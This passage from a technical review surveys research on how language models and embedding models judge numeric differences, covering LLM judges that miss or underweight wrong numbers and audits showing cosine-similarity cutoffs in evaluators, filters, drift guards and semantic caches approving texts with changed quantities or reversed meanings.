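Marjieh and colleagues count every wrong choice as a sign of bias towards the digits. This is less certain for Llama 3.1 8B, which was wrong 47% of the time. Random guessing would be wrong 50% of the time and always matching digits 100%, so the model may have been close to guessing. A control in which the same tube was closer by both measures would have helped to separate digit matching from general unreliability, but the test didn't include one.

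GPT-4o's result is the most useful for understanding the grading error. Its similarity ratings depended on digits far more than Llama 3.1 70B's did, but it almost never chose the wrong tube, whereas Llama chose the wrong one in more than a tenth of the three-digit problems. A model's similarity ratings therefore don't reliably predict whether it can compare two values correctly when a task requires it.

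### The same digits as years

Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *The Other Mind*, repeated the experiment with 12 models and the numbers from 1525 to 2524. They then changed the word "number" in the prompt to "year". For the years, they added a third measure, which works with the logarithm of each year's distance from 2025. Four of the larger models had these R-squared values:

| Model | Numbers: log-linear | Numbers: edit | Years: log-linear | Years: edit | Years: relative to 2025 |
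|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.71 | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.71 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.54 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.31 |

Log-linear distance again predicted most models' ratings of numbers best, and GPT-4o's ratings followed edit distance more closely than any other model's did. For years, log-linear distance was a weaker predictor for all four models in the table, and the measure based on 2025 was the best predictor for three of them. Many models treated years far from the present as more alike, especially future years.

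Changing one word in the prompt changed the similarity ratings for the same digits. Presenting 15 and 5 as the starting values of a variable might change the ratings again, but neither study tested this. The closest is the `int()` prompt, which specifies only the value's type.

Li and colleagues also computed cosines between embeddings of the years, using models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba's Qwen team. In all three, edit distance predicted the cosines better than log-linear distance did. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* gives a simple example of the same tendency, in which two widely used embedding models placed "2.5 meters" closer to "7.5 meters" than to "3 meters", presumably because the first two both contain ".5".

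### Models that reason before they answer

These experiments all used models from 2024 or early 2025 that gave their ratings without extended reasoning. Marjieh and colleagues (2025) left reasoning models to future work and noted that reasoning might fundamentally change how a model rates similarity. Later studies haven't repeated the million ratings with reasoning models, but some have tested related abilities.

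*Large Decision Models* (2026) compared models' immediate answers with the answers the same models gave after reasoning step by step. On date arithmetic, comparisons of amounts and legal deadlines, immediate answers were right 56% to 66% of the time and reasoned answers 98% to 100%. For Gemma 4 31B, reasoning corrected all 62 mistakes in a set of 161 calculations and introduced no new ones. Wrong immediate answers were typically off by only a day or a few dollars. These tasks are harder than noticing that 15 and 5 differ, so a reasoning model should rarely miss that difference.

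Differences in notation may still cause errors when language models compare numbers. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) found in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* that language models that can solve mathematical problems made errors when asked which of $5.7\times10^2$ and 580 is larger. A grader has a milder version of this problem when the code has 15 and the student writes "fifteen".

Reasoning also doesn't guarantee that a model's final answer follows from its own numbers. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025) asked models which of two entities had the larger value of some quantity, and separately asked them for the values. Reasoning made the Qwen3 models' choices more consistent with the values they had given, but inconsistencies remained, partly because the models sometimes recalled different values under different prompts. This cause doesn't apply when both numbers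 are in the text.

A model that compares 15 and 5 perfectly still has to turn the difference into a rating, and reasoning seems to help much less with that. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026) had three models score texts on 16 versions of a rating scale that varied in format, range and the use of negative numbers. Raising the models' reasoning effort from the lowest to the highest level made the scores only slightly less dependent on the scale. With Qwen3.8 27B, though, changing the range moved more texts to a different category at the highest effort (22.0%) than at the lowest (19.1%).

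## Experiments on LLM judges: noticing an error and lowering the score

An LLM judge can pass a wrong answer because it doesn't notice the wrong number, or because it notices but lowers the score too little. GPT-4 did the second when it scored the explanation with 5 in place of 15. One case can't show which failure is more common, but larger experiments on altered texts and students' answers give better evidence.

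A judge's average score can't separate the two failures. Suppose a judge notices a wrong value with probability $d$ and then lowers the score by $w$. The average drop in the score is

$$\Delta = d\,w$$

A judge that notices every wrong value and takes off 0.1 has the same average drop as a judge that notices one wrong value in five and takes off 0.5. The first judge needs a bigger penalty, while more careful reading would help the second. To tell them apart, researchers have to look at individual scores, read the judge's explanations, or put the right value where the judge is very unlikely to miss it.

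### Wrong numbers that leave the score unchanged

*Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues, 2024) introduces a test set called FBI. GPT-4-Turbo answered 500 prompts and then altered its own answers, and graduate students checked the altered versions by hand. Of the 2,400 altered answers in the set, 1,884 contain a fault and 516 contain only harmless changes. In 74 of the faulty answers, the fault is a wrong number in a factual text, such as 1887 for 1987. Another 83 use a number from the question incorrectly, mostly in solutions to math problems.

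The judge scored the original and the altered answer separately, without a reference answer. Doddapaneni and colleagues counted an error as missed if the judge did not lower the score. These are the results for GPT-4-Turbo as the judge:

| Prompt | Number errors missed | Miscopied numbers missed | Harmless edits that changed the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 70% | 17% | 17% |
| Score and explanation | 59% | 14% | 29% |
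| With a scoring rubric | 77% | 23% | 4% |
| With one named quality to check | 76% | 31% | 4% |
| With both | 80% | 30% | 3% |

GPT-4-Turbo missed most of the number errors but caught most of the miscopied numbers, probably because it needed outside knowledge to detect the number errors. To recognize that 1887 was wrong, for example, it had to know that the correct year was 1987. A miscopied number contradicts the question, which was part of the prompt, and often causes errors in the calculation that follows, so the judge has several chances to notice it.

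The other judges did worse. When prompted for a score and an explanation, Claude 3 Opus missed 66 of the 74 number errors and Gemini 1.5 Pro missed 63. Of the 83 miscopied numbers, Claude 3 Opus missed 41 and Gemini 1.5 Pro missed 28.

Doddapaneni and colleagues observe that GPT-4-Turbo caught more errors with simple prompts than with detailed ones, but some of the simple prompt's catches were probably luck. With the prompt for a score and an explanation, the judge lowered the score for 41% of the number errors, but it also changed the score for 29% of the harmless edits (last column of the table). With the rubric, the figures were 23% and 4%. The comparison is rough because the harmless edits came from all kinds of task and included paraphrases of whole answers.

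The prompts with a rubric also used a scale from 1 to 3, on which a judge could not deduct just a tenth of the marks for an error. When Doddapaneni and colleagues widened the scale to 1 to 5, the judge missed slightly fewer errors, so the narrower scale had prevented it from recording some small penalties.

Even with both answers side by side, GPT-4-Turbo often failed to choose the one without the number error. It saw each pair twice, in both orders, and could pick the better answer or call them equally good. When it gave only a verdict, it chose the original in 29 of 74 cases and the altered version in one. In 22 cases it called both answers correct, and in the other 22 its verdict changed when the order was reversed. With the best prompt, which named the quality to check, it chose the original in 45 cases. A side-by-side comparison shows the judge that two numbers differ, but for a date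 or a statistic the judge still has to know which is right.

### The same errors with a reference answer

When the prompt included the original answer as a reference, GPT-4-Turbo's miss rate fell to 8% for number errors and 5% for miscopied numbers. These figures are not comparable with the earlier ones, because Doddapaneni and colleagues changed the measure. With a reference, they counted an error as missed only if the altered answer received a perfect 10. A score of 9 counted as a catch. The full distribution is more informative:

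| Score out of 10 | Answers with a number error | Answers with a miscopied number |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 4 |
| 9 | 21 | 4 |
| 8 | 15 | 3 |
| Below 8 | 32 | 72 |

Of the 74 answers with a number error, 42 (57%) would pass if the pass mark were 8, compared with only 11 of the 83 answers (13%) with a miscopied number.

A score of 9 also doesn't prove that the judge detected the error. GPT-4-Turbo scored 37% of the answers with harmless edits below 10, so it often lowered the score when nothing was wrong. The number of perfect scores can be misleading when a judge rarely gives them. Llama 3 70B gave a 10 to only 2 of the answers with a number error, but it gave 53 of them a 9, and it gave a 10 to just 13% of the answers with harmless edits.

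The lighter penalty for number errors may be reasonable. One wrong year in a long factual answer leaves most of the answer correct, while a miscopied number in a mathematical problem usually leads to a wrong result. Much of the difference between the two columns probably comes from how heavily the judge weighted each kind of error, since it was given the correct number in both cases.

### Errors that the explanation names

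The explanations give more direct evidence. Doddapaneni and colleagues took the cases in which GPT-4-Turbo, working without a reference, had not lowered its score. They had GPT-3.5-Turbo read the judge's explanations and report whether they mentioned any error. This splits the 74 number errors into three groups:

| Prompt | Score lowered | Error named, score not lowered | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
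| Score and explanation | 30 | 3 | 41 |
| With a scoring rubric | 17 | 7 | 50 |
| With one named quality to check | 18 | 16 | 40 |
| With both | 15 | 12 | 47 |

Most of the misses fall in the last column, so on this evidence the main problem in 2024 was that judges without a reference didn't notice wrong numbers in factual texts. But the judge sometimes named an error without lowering the score (the middle column). When the prompt told it to check for fabricated content, it did this in 16 of the 56 answers whose scores it left unchanged. It apparently noticed about as many errors under this prompt as under the simpler one (34 and 33), but it penalised only 18 of them rather than 30. Perhaps it didn't regard a wrong figure as a fabrication.

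The judge more often mentioned an error without lowering the score when the error was in arithmetic, such as 2 + 3 = 6. Under the simpler prompt, it left 34 such scores unchanged, and 15 of the explanations for them mentioned an error.

These counts could be too high or too low. GPT-3.5-Turbo checked for any reported error, not specifically the inserted one, and a judge can detect an error without mentioning it in a short explanation.

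### Wrong numbers next to the right ones

*NumPert* (Aarnes and Setty, 2025) tested how well language models judge whether claims from fact-checking organisations are true or false. The prompt included the evidence for each claim, so the models didn't have to remember the right number. In one test, Aarnes and Setty took 213 true claims, raised the numbers by 10%, which made the claims false, and wrote the new numbers in words. As a control, they also wrote the correct numbers in words for the same claims. If a model labelled one of these control claims false, a wrong number couldn't be the reason.

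| Model | Called false with the number 10% too high | Called false with the right number |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 56.8% | 7.0% |
| GPT-4o | 73.2% | 19.7% |
| GPT-5 | 86.4% | 23.0% |
| Qwen3-32B without reasoning | 58.8% | 14.1% |
| Qwen3-32B with reasoning | 78.2% | 15.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning | 83.6% | 20.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning | 82.6% | 28.2% |

GPT-5 rejected about 30 percentage points more of the wrong claims than GPT-4o-mini, but also 16 points more of the correct ones, so roughly half of its advantage came from rejecting more claims overall. The rest looks like a real improvement, since the gap between the rejection rates for wrong and correct claims was 63 points for GPT-5 and about 50 for GPT-4o-mini. Reasoning before the verdict widened this gap from 45 points to 63 for Qwen3-32B but narrowed it from 63 to 54 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

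The models caught larger errors more often. When Aarnes and Setty replaced the numbers with random ones of the same length, GPT-4o-mini rejected 79% of the claims, GPT-4o 91% and GPT-5 89%. The notation may explain part of the improvement over the 10% errors, because the random numbers stayed in digits.

A model that can only judge a claim true or false still has to decide how large a discrepancy makes it false, and its written reasoning sometimes shows that decision. One claim put New York's federal stimulus money at about $13,200 per COVID-19 case, while the evidence gave $12,000. Gemini 2.5 Flash noticed the discrepancy but judged the claim "essentially true, even with minor discrepancies". After Aarnes and Setty added examples of false claims with wrong numbers to the prompt, the same model rejected the claim because "the numbers don't align". The examples changed how much weight the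 model gave to a mismatch it had already noticed.

Qwen3-32B made an even clearer mistake on a claim that a decision on health insurance affected 34,000 veterans, when the highest figure in the evidence was 23,000. The model wrote almost 7,000 tokens of reasoning, mentioned the lower figure 198 times and the higher one 135 times, and still gave the wrong verdict. With the added examples, it rejected the claim in about 200 tokens.

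Minus signs caused a similar problem. Aarnes and Setty changed a percentage in 51 claims from, for example, 4% to −4%. GPT-5 rejected only a third of the altered claims. In the reasoning that Aarnes and Setty read, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-32B often dismissed the minus sign as a typing error.

These examples can't show how many errors were of this kind. Aarnes and Setty read the reasoning for cases that the model got wrong at first and right after they changed the prompt. That selection favours cases in which the model had already identified the number and only needed to apply a stricter standard. A tolerance of 10% is also defensible for some news claims, though not for the value of a variable.

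### One altered sentence in a document

*Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks* (Aksoy, Sabrio and colleagues, 2026) studied weighting more directly. The judges compared two copies of a Wikipedia passage that differed in one sentence, and scored their similarity from 0 to 100. The passages were 1 to 19 sentences long. The change was an added "not", an "and" swapped with an "or", or a name replaced by another from the same article.

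Six of the seven judges were much newer than the models in the earlier tests: three versions of GPT-5.6 (Luna, Terra and Sol), Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Gemma 4. The seventh was GPT-4o. All seven lowered the score most for negation, less for a replaced name and least for a swapped conjunction. Aksoy and colleagues counted dates as names but give no separate result for them. They didn't test quantities as a class, so the results don't show where a change from 15 to 5 would rank.

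The size of the penalty varied between judges. For a single sentence and its negation, the average score ranged from 18 for GPT-4o and Gemma to 52 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Over all passage lengths, GPT-4o scored swapped conjunctions 37 points higher than negations, while the GPT-5.6 models scored them only 5 or 6 points higher.

Scores rose with the length of the passage for every judge. A simple calculation gives an idea of how much they should rise. Suppose a judge scores each of $k$ sentences separately and takes the average. The unchanged sentences score 1 each, and the altered sentence scores $s$. The result is

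$$S=100\cdot\frac{k-1+s}{k}$$

GPT-5.6 Sol gave a single negated sentence 52, so $s$ is 0.52 and a ten-sentence passage should score 95.2. Even if the altered sentence scored 0, the passage would still score 90. An embedding that averages its token vectors dilutes a change in the same way. GPT-4o evidently didn't average. At nearly every length, its scores were below what the formula gives for $s=0$, so it treated one altered sentence as affecting the meaning of the others.

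For passages of 15 to 19 sentences that contained a negation, GPT-5.6 Sol gave 99% of the pairs a score of at least 90, compared with 16% for GPT-4o. Sol's higher scores are sensible as ratings of overall similarity, because nearly all of the text is identical. Using them as grades would be dangerous, because a student who includes a false statement in a long explanation would lose far fewer points than one who makes the same statement in a single line.

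Scores were also usually higher when Aksoy and colleagues put the altered sentence among sentences from an unrelated article. The average rose for 19 of the 21 combinations of judge and alteration, by up to 9.7 points. They suggest this happened because the altered sentence had no related sentences to contradict. The alteration's position in the passage had a smaller effect for most judges, but GPT-4o and Gemma lowered the score by up to 5 or 6 points more when it came in the first half.

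### How the definition of similarity changes the penalty

The main prompt in these tests told the judge to consider underlying concepts and ideas instead of wording. It divided the scale into four bands and described documents in the top band, 76 to 100, as sharing the same core idea, information and topic. Aksoy and colleagues repeated the experiment on Gemma with three other prompts, using the same passages and alterations.

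Removing the descriptions of the bands raised Gemma's average score for negated passages from 81 to 91. Replacing them with the levels of the SemEval scale instead lowered it to 64. Nearly half of the negated pairs then received exactly 66, the highest score in the level for texts that are roughly equivalent but differ in something important. Gemma's score for the same kind of error thus depended on the prompt's definition of similarity.

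This is good evidence about weighting because Aksoy and colleagues also tested identical passages. Under these three prompts, Gemma gave identical passages a score of 100 more than 99% of the time, so it should also have given 100 to any pair in which it missed the alteration completely. A score of 98 therefore probably means that Gemma detected a difference and took off two points. With the SemEval levels, 98 was its most common score for the swapped conjunctions that it placed in the top level, even though the prompt reserved that level for completely equivalent texts.

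The third alternative was meant to remove the judge's discretion. Gemma listed the facts in each passage as a subject, a relation and an object, and a program calculated how many of them matched exactly. The program weighted the facts consistently, but the scores were unreliable because Gemma described the same fact differently from one reading to the next. Identical passages averaged only 58, and an altered pair scored higher than an identical pair of the same length 37% to 41% of the time.

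Individual scores were also noisy in the main experiment. The judges scored some single-sentence pairs twice and gave the same score both times in only 19% to 70% of cases, depending on the model. The two scores differed by an average of 2.5 to 10.8 points, again depending on the model. For the noisier judges, this variation could easily hide a small deduction for one wrong word.

### Student mathematics and partial credit

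The similarity experiments had no correct scores to compare against, whereas *RealMath-Eval* has expert scores for its 224 solutions by high-school students. The experts used a step-by-step rubric. The four judges, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Qwen 3.5 Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2, used the same rubric and had to analyse the steps before giving a score.

None of the LLM judges matched the expert's mark on more than 38% of the solutions. Qwen 3.5 Plus was off by at least two points on 26% of them, Gemini 3 Pro on 29%, GPT-5.2 on 41% and DeepSeek-V3.2 on 49%. Ambiguity in the rubric doesn't explain this, because a second human marker agreed exactly with the first on 82% of a sample of 50 solutions and never differed by two points.

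The researchers sorted Gemini 3 Pro's 64 large disagreements by cause. A language model made the first classification, and experts corrected it:

| Cause | Cases | Typical disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of an error | 26 | The judge gives credit for work that follows from a mistake |
| Logical rigour | 20 | The judge is lenient about a gap in the argument |
| Process | 18 | The student skips steps or uses an unusual format |

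In the largest category, the dispute was over how many marks to deduct for a mistake. The rigour category is less clear because it includes both gaps the judge overlooked and gaps it treated as minor.

In one published case, a student simplifying a trigonometric function replaced $2\sin x\cos x$ with $2\sin 2x$ instead of $\sin 2x$, introducing an extra factor of 2. Gemini 3 Pro found the mistake and called it a "Major Error", but then gave the student credit for reasoning correctly from the wrong function. It awarded 11 points out of 14, while the expert awarded 2. The wrong function happened to have the same minimum as the right one on the interval in question, which made the later steps look better than they were.

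In another case, the student checked only the first few terms of a sequence and left a term out of a sum. The judge identified both errors but gave the solution 10 out of 14, while the expert gave it 5. Both cases resemble GPT-4's response to the wrong value of num, but here the judge was a much stronger model and had a detailed rubric.

Gemini's marking was wrong by this rubric, though schools commonly give credit for correct work after a mistake. The researchers also tried a prompt that made Gemini 3 Pro verify the solution before marking it. With this prompt, the share of solutions on which it was off by at least two points rose from 28.7% to 34.8%. That share should have fallen if overlooked errors had been the main problem.

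Tests with artificial errors may overstate how well judges mark real students' work. When Gemini 3 Pro marked solutions that language models had written to the same problems, it was off by two points or more only 13% of the time. *RealMath-Eval* found that students' errors were more varied and less predictable than the models' errors. Rewriting 72 of the badly marked student solutions in a standard style corrected few of the marks, which suggests that untidy presentation wasn't the main cause of the marking errors.

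### The scale on which the judge answers

After an LLM judge assesses an answer, it has to express the assessment as a number. *Same Judgment, Different Scores* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) varied only this last step. GPT-5-mini scored the same answers by the same criteria on 13 scales, such as 0 to 5, 0 to 100 and 0.74 to 1.48. Kim and colleagues then converted all the scores to a range from 0 to 100.

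On average over the other twelve scales, 14.2% of the scores differed by more than 10 points from the score on the 0 to 5 scale, and 5.7% differed by more than 20. Differences of more than 10 points were most common on the unusual scale from 0.74 to 1.48, at 24% of scores. Some of the difference is probably ordinary variation between runs, since on one set of conversational prompts the figure for that scale was 28.8% in the main experiment and 13.8% in a later one.

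The end points of the scale mattered more than its width. With a range from 6.0 to 7.0, 16% of the scores changed by more than 10 points, compared with 81.5% for a range from 6.2 to 7.2. This is probably because the judge tends to give round numbers. If it gives a perfect answer a 7 on the second scale, the converted score is only 80 out of 100.

Scores moved by more than 10 points in 11.8% of cases on problems with a checkable answer, such as mathematics and programming, and in 19.9% of cases on tasks like judging writing. A judge can put a plainly right or wrong answer at one end of the scale, but to weigh a fault against several merits it needs the numbers in between, which have no fixed meaning. Rating the similarity of two explanations is closer to judging writing, even if the fault is a checkable number.

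The 0 to 1 scale, which Oli and colleagues used for code explanations, doesn't seem to make judges lenient. GPT-5-mini's average scores were 0.5 to 4.4 points lower on it than on the 0 to 5 scale in all six main sets of tasks.

### Model generation and the task

The tests share too few models to show clearly how either failure has changed over time, but two of them include GPT-4o. In *NumPert*, GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at separating wrong numbers from right ones. In the similarity tests by Aksoy and colleagues, the GPT-5.6 models took off fewer points than GPT-4o for a negated sentence. Newer models may therefore notice more errors without penalising them more heavily, but this evidence is only suggestive because the two tests used different newer models and different kinds of error.

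The task makes a clearer difference. In tests by Doddapaneni and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo graded answers against a reference and gave less than 8 out of 10 to 72 of the 83 answers with a miscopied number. When Oli and colleagues asked the closely related GPT-4 for the similarity of two sentences, one of which had the wrong value, it gave 0.8. Both models were given the right number. The errors weren't equally severe, because a miscopied number affects the rest of a mathematical solution more than a wrong value affects the rest of a sentence about num. Still, the contrast fits Gemma's results, in which a new definition of similarity changed the penalty by tens of points.

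When a recent judge scores an explanation of code that has 5 in place of 15, it should usually notice the error if the prompt includes the line of code or an expert's sentence that states the value. The more likely failure in that case is deducting too little. If the prompt includes neither, the judge may have no way to notice the error, as with the student who miscounted the array.

None of these five experiments measured how much a 2026 model deducts for a changed quantity when it rates similarity. A changed number is more like a replaced name than a negation, because it leaves the action and the variable's name as they were. All seven judges penalised replaced names less than negations, so a changed number may score higher than the 18 to 52 they gave a sentence and its negation.

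## Audits of similarity thresholds in deployed systems

Deployed software often decides whether two texts are equivalent by embedding them, computing their cosine similarity and comparing it with a fixed cutoff. If texts with different numbers score above the cutoff, the software treats them as equivalent, and nobody might check them afterward.

### Default cutoffs

In August 2026, Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, audited several of these checks and listed the cutoffs they come with:

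| Software | What it decides | Cosine cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| LlamaIndex's answer evaluator | Whether an answer is correct | 0.80 |
| LangChain's redundancy filter | Whether a document repeats another one | 0.95 |
| A semantic cache | Whether a stored reply can answer a new question | 0.80 |
| A drift guard in one production system | Whether a rewritten instruction still means the same | 0.60 |

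LlamaIndex and LangChain are widely used libraries for building applications on language models. The drift guard raises an alarm when 1 minus the cosine is above 0.4, meaning the cosine is below 0.60. Frias also inspected 11 of 36 places in public code that looked like such checks. Nine of the 11 were cosine cutoffs, with values from 0.30 to 0.95.

A changed number causes a different error in each system. The evaluator marks a wrong value as correct. The filter discards one of two documents that give different figures, so the reader never learns that they disagree. The cache returns one year's figure for a question about another year, and the guard lets an altered dose through.

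The defaults also don't account for the differences between embedding models that Tacheny measured. A cutoff of 0.8 can be fairly strict or very lax depending on the model.

In an example from LlamaIndex's *Embedding Similarity Evaluator* documentation, the answer "The sky is yellow" has a cosine similarity of 0.918 with the reference answer "The sky is blue". It passes at the example's cutoff of 0.6 and would also pass at the default of 0.8. The page warns that a high score doesn't mean the answer is correct, since embedding similarity mainly captures relevancy. LangChain's *EmbeddingsRedundantFilter* page gives a default threshold of 0.95 without a similar warning.

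### A guard that caught none of 56 changes

Frias tested the drift guard on 56 rewritten instructions whose meaning had changed and 15 whose meaning had not. The instructions came from two corpora. A separate session with no access to the first corpus or the project's code wrote the second.

The guard caught none of the 56 changes. Their cosines ran from 0.832 to 0.9997, far above the cutoff of 0.60. Replacing "withhold" with "administer" in the instruction "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness" gave a cosine of 0.9608.

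The guard also approved all 15 faithful rewrites, so it approved everything it checked. A cutoff set too low could explain this result, but a better one wouldn't have helped much. Balanced accuracy averages the share of changes caught and the share of faithful rewrites approved, so a check that approves everything scores 0.5. Even when Frias chose the cutoff using the test data, balanced accuracy reached only 0.573 on the first corpus and 0.550 on the second.

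AUROC shows why, because it doesn't depend on a cutoff. Here, AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen changed instruction has a lower cosine similarity to its original than a randomly chosen faithful rewrite does.

| Kind of change | First corpus | Second corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker obligation, such as "must" to "should" | 0.000 | 0.125 |
| Different quantity or unit | 0.160 | 0.067 |
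| Negation | 0.433 | 0.442 |
| Deleted constraint | 0.480 | 0.467 |

In the second corpus, an instruction with a wrong quantity scored as more similar to the original than a faithful rewrite did about 93% of the time. For negations, which researchers have studied much more, the rate was close to chance. Every class was compared with the same faithful rewrites, so changing a quantity generally moved the embedding less than adding a negation did.

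These figures come from very small samples. The first corpus has only five faithful rewrites, and its AUROC of 0.160 equals 4 favourable comparisons out of 25, so it may have been computed from as few as five altered instructions. The second corpus's result is in the same direction, but that corpus has only ten faithful rewrites.

### Why errors can score above faithful rewrites

An AUROC near 0.5 means that the score ranks the texts no better than chance, while an AUROC near 0 means that it consistently ranks texts with errors above faithful rewrites. The reversal happens when the score depends mostly on wording and the errors change fewer words than the faithful rewrites do.

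People can change an instruction's meaning by changing one word, but they tend to replace most of the words when they restate it in fresh language. Frias measured this overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of distinct words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words in both combined. The index averaged about 0.72 between an instruction and its reversal, and about 0.06 between an instruction and a full restatement.

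Take the instruction "Set num to 15 before the loop starts" and four variants of it. The cosines in the last column are invented, to show what a fairly good embedding model might produce:

| Variant | Value | Word overlap | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Set num to 15 before the loop begins" | Right | 0.78 | 0.97 |
| "Set num to 5 before the loop starts" | Wrong | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| "Give num its initial value of fifteen ahead of the loop" | Right | 0.20 | 0.80 |
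| "Give num its initial value of five ahead of the loop" | Wrong | 0.20 | 0.72 |

This model's AUROC can be 0 or 1 depending on which sentences go into the test. The natural test would compare the second variant, a small edit with the wrong value, with the third, a full restatement with the right value. The wrong variant has the higher cosine, so the AUROC is 0. When two variants have the same word overlap, the one with the right value always has the higher cosine, so the AUROC is 1.

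### Holding word overlap fixed

Frias built a corpus of 20 original texts, ten for testing whether two hypotheses are the same and ten for testing whether a constraint has survived a rewrite. Each original has four variants, one for each combination of same or different decision and close or distant wording, which makes 80 pairs. An earlier corpus written by hand had failed its own check because two groups that should have had matching average overlap had averages of 0.72 and 0.52. For the new corpus, Frias matched the overlap for each original separately and without running any embedding model, so that the models' scores couldn't influence the choice of sentences.

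The audit covered nine configurations of seven embedding models. The natural comparison was between pairs with close wording but different decisions and pairs with distant wording but the same decision. In this comparison, the AUROC was exactly 0 in 13 of the 18 combinations of configuration and task, and at most 0.04 in the rest. When Frias compared only pairs with the same level of overlap, the AUROC for the same configurations ranged from 0.440 to 0.815.

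The grid also tests whether the cosine can tell close wording from distant wording when the decision is the same. The AUROC was between 0.975 and 1 for every configuration, so all the models tracked wording almost perfectly, but only some tracked the decision as well.

The best results came from distinguishing a complete reversal from a paraphrase when both shared about 72% of their words with the original, which is the distinction that matters most for a guard. The two strongest models, from the BGE and mxbai families, had AUROCs of 0.90 and 0.895 on the hypotheses and 0.79 and 0.82 on the constraints. The drift guard's own model, a version of nomic-embed-text cut to 256 dimensions, stayed near chance in the matched comparisons, with AUROCs of 0.535 and 0.440. Restoring the full number of dimensions made little difference.

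Some embeddings evidently do represent such differences, so the claim that embeddings can't needs qualifying. A test that doesn't control for word overlap will hide this. Frias also nearly drew the wrong conclusion from such a test. Without matching for overlap, reversals moved the embedding less than restatements in all 180 cases, and for a while this was one of the audit's main findings. With overlap held fixed, reversals moved the embedding more than restatements in 29 of 36 comparisons.

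The figures for changed quantities need the same caution. They come from the drift guard's corpora, so they show what happens with the kind of text a guard normally receives. But those corpora weren't matched for overlap, so the figures don't show that the model had lost the number. The high AUROCs are for reversals such as "withhold" and "administer". Frias gives no separate matched result for quantities, so it remains unknown whether the strongest models would distinguish 15 from 5 equally well.

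### One cutoff for every wording

A model that ranks texts correctly at each level of overlap can still misclassify them when one cutoff is applied to all levels. In the invented example, a cutoff of 0.95 rejects both wrong variants but also the correct restatement. A cutoff of 0.76 accepts both correct variants but also the copy with 5 in place of 15. Balanced accuracy is 0.75 at both cutoffs. A cutoff of 0.85 produces both errors, and balanced accuracy falls to 0.5.

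Frias found that in real models, the best cutoff for close wording and the best one for distant wording differed by 0.11 to 0.56, with a median of 0.264. Frias also tested five cutoffs taken from published software and advice. Across all the models and both tasks, their balanced accuracy never exceeded 0.70, and the median was 0.525.

With its default threshold of 0.8, LlamaIndex's evaluator accepted between 42.5% and 85% of the wrong answers in Frias's corpora, depending on the embedding model. Its acceptance rate for right answers was only 2.5 to 17.5 percentage points higher. In 20% to 90% of cases, LangChain's filter discarded a document that disagreed with the one it kept. Frias also found that the test suites of four such components included no pairs of texts with similar wording and different decisions, so they couldn't have revealed the problem. Some obvious repairs that Frias tried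 failed on the second corpus.

The audit is small and has a single author, and only one person labelled the pairs. Each cell has only ten pairs, so most individual results could be due to chance. One language model generated the texts, which are short instructions about software and clinical trials. It wrote the second corpus in a session isolated from the first, but that is not equivalent to using an independent person. Frias examined only one deployed system from end to end, and tested the LlamaIndex and LangChain components on the audit's own corpora rather than in working applications. The general point about word overlap is convincing because it follows from how the comparison works, but the exact error rates could be quite different elsewhere.

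### Stored answers to a different question

Other groups provide evidence from semantic caches, which save time and money by storing a language model's replies and reusing one when a new question looks similar enough to an old one. *Generative Caching for Structurally Similar Prompts and Responses* (Chakraborty, Nath and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a shopping program that is told to buy 12 AAA batteries and then to buy a USB-C cable. A cache can treat the two instructions as equivalent and return the steps for buying batteries. The documentation for GPTCache, a popular open-source cache, describes plain vector distance as "simple, fast, but not very accurate" and offers slower alternatives (*How to better configure your cache*, 2023).

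Business questions are particularly risky because they often differ only in a date. *Conversational Query Engine for Mixed-Modality Heterogeneous Enterprise Data Sources* (Rathore, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a PayPal system that answers employees' questions about company data. The paper reports that requests for the same metric in Q1 2024 and Q1 2025 often have a cosine similarity above 0.95 with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large.

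One team tested its cache on 200 questions. A stored answer was the right one to reuse for 54 of them and the wrong one for the other 146. The embedding cutoff rejected 7 of the 54 correct matches and none of the 146 wrong ones, so on these questions it was worse than having no cutoff. The system avoided wrong answers because it also checked other things, such as whether the two questions named the same period.

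The 146 wrong matches don't give an error rate for ordinary use, because Rathore and colleagues deliberately filled the test with questions that an embedding would confuse. Only 62 of the 146 are in the group with a different metric, region or time period. The others include reversed meanings and different kinds of request.

*Evaluating Temporal Semantic Caching and Workflow Optimization in Agentic Plan-Execute Pipelines* (Merchant, Bhure and colleagues, 2026) tested a cache on questions about industrial equipment, many of which contain a machine number or a date. The cache found candidates with a loose cosine cutoff of 0.75. A small language model then read the new and stored questions together and accepted a match only if the pair scored at least 0.92.

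With this second check, the cache reused a stored answer for 36 of 80 questions, and its published precision of 0.75 means that 9 of those answers were still wrong. One question asked for the cooling load of Chillers 6 and 9 in the first week of December 2020. The cache returned an answer about a different measurement, for Chiller 6 alone, in June 2020, and the second model had scored the match at 0.97. Merchant and colleagues write that the errors were concentrated among questions with different parameters, though they don't count how many involved a number. The true total could be higher than 9, because they counted a reuse as correct if the cache held an answer to the question, whether or not it returned that answer.

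A stricter cutoff does reduce such errors, at a high price. *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching* measured both effects on two sets of queries:

| Cosine cutoff | Chatbot prompts answered from the cache | Error rate | Search queries answered from the cache | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 99.7% | 11.4% | 85.6% | 34.3% |
| 0.97 | 72.8% | 5.2% | 28.1% | 4.7% |
| 0.99 | 36.1% | 2.7% | 10.9% | 1.4% |

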